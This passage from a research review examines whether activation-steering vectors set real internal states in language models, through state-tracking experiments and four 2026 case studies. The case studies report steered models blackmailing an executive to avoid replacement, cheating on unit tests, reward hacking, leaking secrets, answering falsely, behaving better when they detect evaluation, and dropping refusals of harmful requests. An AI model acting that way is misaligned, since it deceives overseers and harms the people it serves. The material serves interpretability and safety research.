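Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. On new sequences they supplied the correct states so far, then edited the activation at layer 12, at the token that gives the current hidden bit. Write μ(s) for the average activation in state s, s̃ for the same state with its hidden bit flipped, and Π for projection onto a subspace of rank 16. The edit was

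h′ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

The model computed the next hidden bit from the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion group and 91% in the dihedral group. Edits of the same rank in other directions had this effect in about 2% of cases, so the model nearly always continued from the state in the text. One dimension was enough for the full effect in the quaternion group, and two in the dihedral group.

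Probes recovered the current hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in every version of the model, because the bit is the word printed there. But the same edit left the next bit at chance in the original model and in a version fine-tuned to give only final answers, so a readout could not have established that later computation uses the edited value as a state.

### Changing the move and injecting a conflicting continuation

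The move-swap test holds the edited state fixed and changes the upcoming move, as in the table. Shih and colleagues used pairs of moves that should lead to different hidden bits. The model's answer matched the move it received more often than it matched the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion group and 68 in the dihedral group.

A second test checks whether the edit transfers an answer as well as the state. The researchers took the activation from a real sequence that had reached the altered state, choosing sequences whose next hidden bit differed from the one the current move should produce. If the model were copying the continuation, it would give the other sequence's bit, but it followed the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral ones. In Mistral-7B, which they trained in the same way, the basic edit worked in 93% and 94% of cases, and the margins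 in the two further tests were between 84 and 89 points.

They also looked for the route by which the edit takes effect. In the quaternion group, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the point where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In the dihedral group, no single connection accounted for more than about a quarter of the effect, but blocking four together removed 69%.

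The edit still worked when the model wrote its own list of states, though less reliably in the quaternion group, where the next bit followed the edit in 66% of cases. Final answers followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases. But once the model has written down an altered state, it can read that state from the text at later steps, so the edit's lasting effect is weaker evidence than its effect on the first step.

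The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because under this rule flipping the hidden bit always flips the next hidden bit, whatever the move. An edit that only inverted the model's next answer would pass too. With one bit, there is little practical difference between changing the state and inverting the answer, but a test using a state with more values would distinguish them. The researchers had also trained these models to write the state down. The experiment is a good example of evidence for a state, but it gives no reason to expect that a typical steering vector sets one.

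### Natural size and the real activation

Shih and colleagues then tried function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that carry information about a task. In the quaternion version of the state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But it was 2.2 times as large as the direct edit and had a cosine of about 0.25 with it, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. The two edits were largely different but had similar effects on behaviour, though later layers might have converted one into the other.

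The past-tense task in Qwen and the translation task in Llama have no update rule for a test to use, so the researchers tested two weaker predictions. If steering restores the activation that a correct demonstration of the task produces, then inserting that real activation at the same layer should work, and so should adding the steering vector at the size of the natural change.

| Edit at the tested layer | Qwen | Llama |
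|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Real activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Each score is a fraction of the gain from patching in the correct activations at this layer and every later layer. Neither prediction held, and the vectors worked only at 77 and 26 times the natural size.

 

The patch may have failed because it was applied too early in the model. The vectors were built from attention heads at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the edits were at layers 7 and 8. The final token may not yet contain information about the task at those layers, because the heads that bring it from the examples have not run. Patching in the real activation would then restore little, and the natural change at those layers would be a poor standard for judging the vector's size. A patch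 just after those heads would be a fairer test. The vectors would still be large compared with the heads' average output on correct prompts, because their coefficients multiply that output by 15 and 10.

The result also covers only one task and one layer per model, and the researchers replaced only the final token's activation. The state could be at other positions, spread over several layers, or formed later. Patching the correct activations into every remaining layer gave the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models, so the final token carries enough information at some depth.

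### Subtracting the vector later and relabelling the answers

If the model quickly turns a steering vector into a state of its own, the effect should survive when the experimenter removes the vector a few layers later. Shih and colleagues added 14 vectors at their usual layers and subtracted them at later layers, keeping what the layers in between had written. Early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect remained only if they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, by which point comparison vectors also affected the answer.

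This counts against quick conversion, but a real state could fail the same test. In the quaternion task, the hidden bit entered at layer 12, and the main connection that read it was at layer 22. Subtracting that edit at layer 15 would probably have erased its effect too, because the main connection would not yet have read the value from the stream.

The relabelling test gives the correct answer one of two arbitrary labels and then swaps them. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the logit difference, label 0 minus label 1, when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the change when label 1 is correct. Then

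S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with one label. S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so steering pushed slightly away from the correct answer. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The vector evidently doesn't supply an abstract signal for "the correct answer". It also doesn't seem to favour output words directly, because adding it only after the last layer had almost no effect on the original tasks.

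### Several predictions for fear

Fear has no update rule, but the experimenter can still hold the edit fixed and vary what the model has to decide. The questions should be ones on which the rival explanations disagree:

| Question | Fear | General reluctance to take risks | Bias towards "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you take this gamble? | Fewer "Yes" | Fewer "Yes" | Fewer "Yes" |
| Will you pay to insure your house? | More "Yes" | More "Yes" | Fewer "Yes" |
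| Will you jump from a window to escape a fire? | More "Yes" | Fewer "Yes" | Fewer "Yes" |

These predictions come from how people behave, and a model's representation of fear might work differently. A safer approach is to measure how frightening text changes the unedited model's answers to each question, then check whether the vector produces the same pattern of changes.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made this kind of comparison in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read about 64 activities, and how well that activation predicted the model's preferences among them. When they steered with 35 of the vectors, the effects on preference tracked the natural correlations (r = 0.85). This agreement is encouraging, but a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant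 could produce most of it, so it is better evidence for that axis than for 35 separate states.

If later computation uses the edited value as a state, the model should also be able to report that state, though this is a weak test. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models steered towards pain and asked about it during the steering mostly answered that nothing had changed (93.6% of reports in a Llama model, and 78.1% and 100% in two Qwen models). These denials don't rule out a state, but they count as a failed test, since a person in pain would normally report it.

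### Installing and removing natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose tests that need no update rule and use only feature values that real prompts produce. Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that elicits the behaviour into a matched prompt that does not. Removal copies the value from the second prompt into the first. Both tests measure the change in behaviour as a fraction of the natural difference between the two prompts.

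Suppose the invented model declines 30% of gambles after a neutral opening and 40% after a frightening one. Copying the fear component from the frightening prompts into the neutral ones raises the neutral rate to 37%, and copying the neutral component into the frightening prompts lowers their rate to 34%. Installation then accounts for 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7, and removal for 6, or 0.6. The calculation does not use the 55% rate that the vector produced at norm 16.

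Che and Li applied the tests to an SAE feature that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. Strongly steering Gemma 2 2B with this feature raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature to a high natural value at the name's last token raised the share by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Installation reproduced 0.12 of the natural difference, and removal eliminated 0.07. The tests can detect effects, since moving a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, and a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a small model scored about 0.95 on both tests.

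The two tests can also give different results. For a direction computed as the difference of means between familiar and unfamiliar names, installation scored 0.89 in Llama but removal scored only 0.07. In Gemma the scores were 0.27 and 0.61. Installing the direction at that site in Llama was nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other components carried the same information.

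A third test, downstream rescue, disrupts the feature and the behaviour with an earlier edit, then restores only the feature. Restoring it recovered 0.88 of the lost behaviour for the agreement features, 0.26 for the Llama direction and 0.09 for the Gemma direction. When Che and Li matched the agreement features' SAE values more exactly, rescue fell to 0.56, because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's encoding of it.

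### Comparing the edit with a prompt

A prompt that induces the state gives the experimenter a whole pattern of activations to compare with the edit. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy. Call the resulting change at a token Δ_prompt, and the change from steering Δ_steer. Their measure of mismatch is

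‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steer‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

A value of 1 means that steering is no closer to the prompt's effect than not steering at all. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 at later ones. The later layers apparently brought the activations closer to those that the prompt produces.

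The invented edit would show the same thing at its own layer. A frightening sentence and its neutral partner lie 20 apart, but only 4 of that is along the fear direction. Adding the vector at norm 16 gives a mismatch of 1.15, and even norm 4 gives 0.98, because most of the natural change lies in other directions. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline. Heyman and Vandeputte used differently worded instructions for the same trait, which also differ from one another. A baseline for fear would best include frightening situations as well as instructions to act afraid, since the instructions may only induce role-play.

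### Removing the direction

If frightening text makes the model decline gambles through the fear direction, removing that direction should weaken the text's effect. In the invented example, the share of gambles declined after a frightening opening should fall from 40% towards 30%, while the share after a neutral opening should stay near 30%. If both shares fell equally, the direction would affect gambling but would not explain the extra refusals after frightening text.

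Two studies found that removing a direction greatly reduced behaviour that models already showed. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction at all 80 layers cut derailed answers from 21 to 9 of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. Removing a random direction changed most of the texts but preserved the behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing a model's persona direction cut its rate of broadly misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, compared with 22% under a matched random removal. Neither removal eliminated the behaviour, so each direction seems to account for much of it but not all.

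Experiments that remove a subspace need a control edit of the same size. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the space spanned by eight emotion vectors from two Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, while removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion space was a much larger edit. After matching for size, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the control, and on film reviews no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

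The matched figures probably understate the role of these directions, because Khan and colleagues matched the sizes by weakening the emotion removal. Judging from their averages, they removed only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger. Removing a larger random space would have matched the sizes while still testing full removal.

A weak result can also come from removing the direction in too few places. Refusals fell by 5 points when Che and Li set the refusal direction to zero at one layer and token, and by 45 when they removed it at every layer and position. A concept may also occupy several directions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), removing the whole span of six emotion vectors impaired emotion recognition more than removing any one of them, but did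 not abolish it.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that passes a behavioural test may not be the only one that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector. For a small edit, the logits o change approximately linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of n. There are then infinitely many equivalent steering vectors, most of them pointing in other directions than v.

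The algebra is correct, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and n would have to satisfy the equation for all of them. An exact solution may not exist, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the space is inert, but they acknowledge that they measured where activations vary, not what later layers ignore. They also used only 200 prompts, so the activations could vary in at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions regardless of what the model does.

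In one set of experiments, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector barely changed classifier scores for traits such as formality and politeness, but it did change the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. The edits with and without the perpendicular vector looked equivalent only because the classifier measured one trait. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects in Llama, but this means little unless both shifted sentiment well beyond its unsteered level.

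A weaker version of their conclusion still holds despite these problems. Raj's steering vectors clearly outperformed random ones, but Raj also cautions that a direction can have a specific effect without being the model's unique representation of a behaviour. More varied tests narrow the set of candidate vectors. Two vectors that produce the same share of declined gambles may lead the model to answer differently about insurance or the fire, and only one may match the change that frightening text produces. If two vectors differ only by a component that affects no later layer, the experimenter need not choose between them, because both set the same value for the rest of the model.

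## Published claims about internal states, examined

Four studies from 2026 attribute a model's behaviour to an internal state: an emotion, awareness of being tested, a belief about who will grade its answer, and a disposition to take risks. The researchers ran different subsets of the checks described so far, so the studies' evidence has different strengths.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

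Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour, including whether it blackmails people or cheats on coding tasks. They call this "functional emotions" and make no claim about experience.

To build the vectors, the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or its synonyms. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. The "desperate" vector therefore contrasts desperation with other emotions, not with a neutral state. They also projected out the main directions of variation in emotionless dialogues, which removes some confounds but not the ones that come with the emotion itself. In one of the desperate stories, a man whose rent cheque has bounced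 takes his belongings to a pawn shop. Peiris objected that a vector from such stories could represent having few options left as well as the feeling of desperation.

Steering strengths in this study are fractions of the average activation norm at the edited layer. In the preference experiment, where the model chose between pairs of activities, the strength was 0.5 at each of several middle layers. This seems far larger than any natural change. Without steering, the "blissful" vector's activation on the 64 activities ran from −0.019 to 0.038. If those values are cosines, like the study's other measurements on single prompts, the most and least blissful activities differ along the vector by less than 6% of the activation's norm. The edit would be about nine times that difference, even at a single layer.

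Steering an activity's description with the blissful vector raised its Elo score (a rating computed from pairwise choices) by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered it by 303. The researchers applied the vectors only to the words that described the activities, then compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B". This is an especially good part of the design, because the vectors couldn't change the scores just by making emotional words more likely. But the steering strength is a problem. When the researchers steered at 0.3 and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this delightful. At 0.5 its description no longer mentioned fraud. A model that picks the steered activity at that strength may no longer represent what the activity is.

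The activations of some emotion vectors predicted the model's preferences better than others. This predictive strength correlated at 0.76 with how pleasant a language model judged each emotion to be, so a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant probably accounts for much of the preference result.

The experiments on misaligned behaviour used much smaller edits, of at most 0.1. In the blackmail test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In the coding test, the model has to pass unit tests that no honest solution can satisfy. The table gives results for one scenario and one coding task:

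| Edit | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. Disruption is unlikely to explain effects that are this large at a small strength and that reverse when the vector's sign is reversed.

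Among the vectors for other emotions, "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common, so an unpleasant tone isn't enough to cause it. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined. The transcripts show that at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead, which gave up its leverage and so didn't count as blackmail.

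Some evidence also comes from the unedited model, where the desperate vector was more active on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, even at tokens before the model's answer. But this correlation is based on only six prompts, however many times the model answered each one. Steering keeps the vector's activation high at every token, which may be unusual even if the edit at each token is not unusual on its own. In an unedited transcript, the activation rises and falls with events, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotion that stays active throughout.

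The model's own text could account for part of the blackmail result. Under the desperate vector, the model wrote frantic reasoning about its imminent destruction before it decided what to do, and an unsteered model might also resort to blackmail after reading that reasoning. Giving that reasoning to an unsteered model would test this. The coding result is harder to explain that way, because the desperate vector increased cheating without any visible emotion in the transcript.

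The evidence supports a specific effect on misaligned behaviour and gives some reason to think that the unedited model uses similar values. To establish this stronger claim, the researchers could apply Che and Li's installation and removal tests to the desperate component.

### A lexical explanation from open models

Emotion vectors also directly promote emotional words. Projected onto the vocabulary, Claude's desperate vector promotes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, argue that effects on vocabulary help explain why emotion steering changes seemingly unrelated behaviour in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models.

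One study reduced the vectors for 27 emotions to two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), and steered along each axis at every layer. In Llama, raising arousal cut refusals on a benchmark of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering along nine random directions barely changed the rate. But the 5% rate comes from the highest steering strength, 0.45, where 29% to 71% of arousal-steered outputs were abnormal text. At a strength of 0.30, the model still refused 59.5% of the requests.

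Sun and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. Refusals and compliant answers begin with different words, and those words have different positions on the two axes, so steering makes one kind of opening more likely. "I can't" appears in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. Raising arousal by 0.30 lowered the first-token log-odds of refusal words relative to compliance words by 5.63.

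To test whether the words matter, they took 21 tokens that mark refusal or compliance, saved their logits at the start of the answer, and kept them at those values for every later token. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model refused:

| Arousal steering | Normal generation | 21 marker tokens frozen | 21 random tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
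| −0.10 | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that freezing the marker tokens makes both the refusals and the effect of steering collapse, but only the refusals do. This is partly because a model that can't raise the logit of "can't" after writing "I" will struggle to phrase a refusal. The effect of steering rose from 3.5 percentage points in normal generation to 18 with the marker tokens frozen. Some of those 18 points could still be lexical, because the saved logits presumably included the vector's effect on the first word. But the experiment doesn't show that steering works mainly through the marker tokens, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that this is the only mechanism.

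Lexical mediation is a strong rival explanation when an emotion vector changes refusals, because the first few words of an answer nearly settle whether it is a refusal. It is a weaker explanation for other behaviours. Lowering arousal by 0.30 also reduced how often Llama agreed with the user on a set of political questions, from 78% to 61%. Those questions were multiple choice, so the answers had no obvious emotional vocabulary for steering to promote. The explanation is also weaker for the Claude results, because the answers "A" and "B" in the preference test have no such vocabulary either, and a blackmail email has no standard opening.

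### Awareness of being evaluated

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to measure this by subtracting vectors for evaluation awareness and watching for worse behaviour.

The researchers built four such vectors from contrasting prompts. Two contrasted system prompts that indicated an evaluation with ones that indicated real use. A third contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The fourth, "Testing vs. Conversation", used one statement that the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation and another that it was having a conversation with a user.

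They subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to 0.1 times the average activation norm at the middle layer. This was about the highest strength that didn't produce noticeably strange output. The 0.1 figure understates the total edit because the edits accumulate in the residual stream. Ten edits of that size in the same direction would add up to the full average norm at the middle layer, unless later layers counteracted them.

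The card's "random" comparison vectors are vectors for unrelated concepts, built from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Only the Testing vs. Conversation vector had much effect in the automated audits, where another model probes for bad behaviour in many scenarios. Subtracting it made the model mention less often that it was being tested and misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests from users and harmful system prompts. The steered model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of Claude Opus 4.5 without steering but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the comparison vectors had much smaller effects.

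This supports a specific effect of one vector, but it casts doubt on the label "evaluation awareness". If all four vectors represented evaluation awareness, subtracting any of them should have similar results. The successful vector may work because of something else in its prompts. Subtracting it pushes the model towards "having a conversation with a user", which could make the model more accommodating whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic suggests another possibility, that considering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, suppressing the thought would also make the model worse at spotting real misuse, and the steered behaviour would not predict the model's behaviour in deployment.

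In three scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every steering vector. This is reassuring only if steering removed the model's awareness of being evaluated. To check, the researchers applied an activation oracle (a model trained to describe activations in words) to 50 random tokens of each blackmail transcript, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated the model's stated awareness and substantially reduced the rate of awareness measured with the oracle, but that rate remained fairly high.

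Both the remaining rate and the reduction are hard to interpret. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts with no awareness in them. The reduction is partly circular because the oracle read a layer that the researchers had edited.

Anthropic steered the model on two sets of biology questions to test whether it was hiding its ability. Accuracy did not change significantly, so the test found no evidence that it was. The result also suggests that steering did little damage, though a gain from honest effort could in principle have offset a loss from disruption.

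Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would behave if it were sure that no one was testing it, so there is no correct answer to compare the steered model with. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), solved this problem by training a model to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering produced the known deployment behaviour, even when the prompt contained a cue that the model had learned to treat as a sign of testing. The researchers had built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't simply have encoded the new habit.

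This is good evidence that contrasting prompts can yield a vector that suppresses evaluation-dependent behaviour. It is weaker support for the Opus 4.6 result, because Anthropic took the system prompts for only two of its four vectors from Hua and colleagues, and those two had little effect. The vector that changed behaviour came from a different pair of sentences, which nobody has tested on a model with a known answer.

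### A vector for automated grading

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a research update from September 2026, concerns a belief about who is judging. To make a steering vector, the researchers averaged the differences in Qwen3.6-27B's activations between the prompts in 270 pairs. One prompt in each pair said that a script would check the answer, and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The researchers added the vector at layer 36, at every token.

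Steering towards the script made the model more likely to let someone die in a simulated workplace, leak company secrets, and give answers it knew to be false. Steering towards the person generally had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that training has given the model different personas for different contexts, including one that treats automatically graded tasks as games to exploit, but they say they are unsure of this interpretation.

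The paper also reports every evaluation tried, and some of the results don't fit. Steering towards the script slightly reduced blackmail, while steering towards the person increased cheating on one coding benchmark and made the model more sycophantic. General ability held up fairly well. Steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy on competition maths, and coding performance didn't differ significantly between the two directions.

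A reader pointed out in a comment that the prompts varied two things at once. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person rated how good it was. The reader wrote four new versions of the grading statement, covering a machine (M) or a human (H) who judges correctness (C) or quality (Q), and computed two directions from the mean activations:

evaluator = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]
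criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The evaluator and criterion directions sum to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original prompts. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so the label "automated grading" describes only about half of it. Its cosine with a vector that contrasted ruthless and ethical instructions was 0.02, so the model's bad behaviour can't be due to ruthlessness that the prompts had built directly into the vector.

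The reader then steered with each direction after projecting out the other, and with one random vector of the same norm as the original. The table gives results for positive steering minus negative steering, in points, first at strength 0.1 and then at 0.3. "Reward hacking" is the gap between how well an answer satisfies a stated grading rule and how good it is in general.

| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward hacking | Truthful answers |
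|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +34, +70 | +16, +58 | +10, +27 | −4.7, −8.5 |
| Evaluator only | 0, +42 | 0, +8 | +11, +22 | −3.2, −4.4 |
| Criterion only | +22, +70 | +42, +54 | −3, +5 | −0.6, −3.8 |
| Random | +6, −18 | −16, −46 | −1, −3 | +1.0, +0.4 |

The reader concludes that violence and leaking follow the criterion, while reward hacking and untruthfulness follow the evaluator. The table clearly supports this for reward hacking. But at the higher strength, the two directions affected truthfulness nearly equally, and the evaluator direction also affected murder.

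The leaking result is the weakest. At a strength of 0.1, the random vector changed the rate by as much as the original vector did, in the opposite direction. With only one random vector, we can't tell whether a 16-point shift is typical. At a strength of 0.3, applying the random vector in either direction lowered the murder rate, from about 70% to 54% and 36%, which looks like general disruption. The effects on reward hacking and truthfulness are more convincing because the random vector barely changed either.

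Separating the directions also showed effects that cancel out in the original vector. The researchers had reported that steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian on personality questions. In the reader's replication, the Machiavellianism score was 34 both without steering and with the original vector at 0.3. The evaluator direction raised it to 44, and the criterion direction lowered it to 27. Someone who tested only the combined vector might have concluded that grading was unrelated to this trait.

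In reply, the researchers built their own comparison vector from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Using it to steer away from the human grader did not make the model more misaligned in the workplace scenarios, which suggests that the harm in those scenarios comes from moving towards the script.

To interpret the original vector, the researchers projected it onto the vocabulary. One end favoured words about code and computers, and the other words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly". These words describe the vector but don't show how the model uses it, and another model given them could predict the steering results no better than one given a description of the prompts. The researchers also varied how closely prompts resembled automatically graded tasks, and these experiments are more relevant to an internal state. The preliminary results pointed in the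 same direction as steering. If they hold up, the model's ordinary response to such prompts would be much better evidence of an internal state than the vector is.

### Risk-taking in self-reports and in behaviour

If one internal state controlled how much risk a model takes, changing it should affect both what the model says about itself and what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in four open models, using two questionnaires and two tasks that involved risk. They applied the same edit at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire and, in a separate context, while it performed a task.

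The paper builds vectors by nine methods, grouped into four families by source: instructions for the task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of a risk-taking disposition, and general personality profiles that don't mention risk. It compares each vector's effect with the spread of effects from random directions.

Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking or personality had larger effects than the random directions in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Vectors derived from the model's own choices had larger effects than the random directions in all 16 tests of behaviour, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, but their effects on self-report stayed within the random range. Only the vectors derived from task instructions changed both, and only weakly. No other family changed both, even at higher strengths.

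The apparent exception depended largely on wording. Kocielnik and colleagues identified twelve directions for lexical shortcuts, mostly cues about quantity, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer had a larger effect than the random directions, while the own-choice vectors kept 74%.

The own-choice vectors have an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters tested them on the same kind of decision that produced them. They might represent a tendency to choose the option with the larger number rather than an appetite for risk. Removing quantity cues makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A fair test would build the vector from choices in one task and apply it to a task with a different format.

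Kocielnik and colleagues also added two vectors at once, one that affected behaviour and one that affected self-report. When both vectors pointed towards risk or both away from it, self-report and behaviour agreed in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, self-report and behaviour showed opposite attitudes to risk in 77% of cases, compared with 8.5% before the reversal.

These results are evidence against a single state of risk-taking that controls both measures, at least in these models and along the directions tested. They don't rule out separate states for self-description and decision-making. They also affect how to interpret other steering experiments. If the invented fear vector increased the model's reports of fear, that would be poor evidence that it would also make the model decline more gambles. If the model declined more gambles but reported no fear, its reports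 might just come from a different representation.

### The four cases compared

The last row shows the grade for each case against the three claims, from weakest to strongest: a change in behaviour, a specific effect, and a state the model uses.

| Question | Emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evaluation awareness, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated grading, Qwen3.6-27B | Risk-taking, four open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
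| What was the claim? | Emotion representations influence preferences and misaligned behaviour | Suppressing awareness of tests reveals some extra misbehaviour | Expecting an automated grader shifts the model's persona | Separate directions control self-report and behaviour |
| How large was the edit? | 0.5 of the activation norm for preferences, at most 0.1 for misaligned behaviour | 0.1 of the middle layer's norm, at every layer | Strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 in the component tests, at one layer | The same strength for questionnaires and tasks |
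| Which comparison vectors? | Other emotions, and reversed vectors | Unrelated concepts | Separated components, one random vector, and a human grader against none | Random directions, and vectors from other sources |
| What readout or other check on the label? | The vector's activation on unedited prompts, across six versions of the blackmail scenario | An activation oracle, which still reported awareness after steering | Projection onto the vocabulary, and preliminary tests with prompts | Removal of directions for lexical shortcuts |
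| What happened to other abilities or behaviour? | Descriptions of activities lost their content at 0.5, and strong anger disrupted planning | No significant change on two biology tests | Slightly worse at maths, with no clear difference in coding | Most vectors affected only one of the two measures |
| Which claim does the evidence support? | A specific effect, with partial evidence for a state | A specific effect of one vector, whose label is uncertain | A specific effect on reward hacking and truthfulness, from a vector that mixes two concepts | Specific effects on each measure, and evidence against one shared state |
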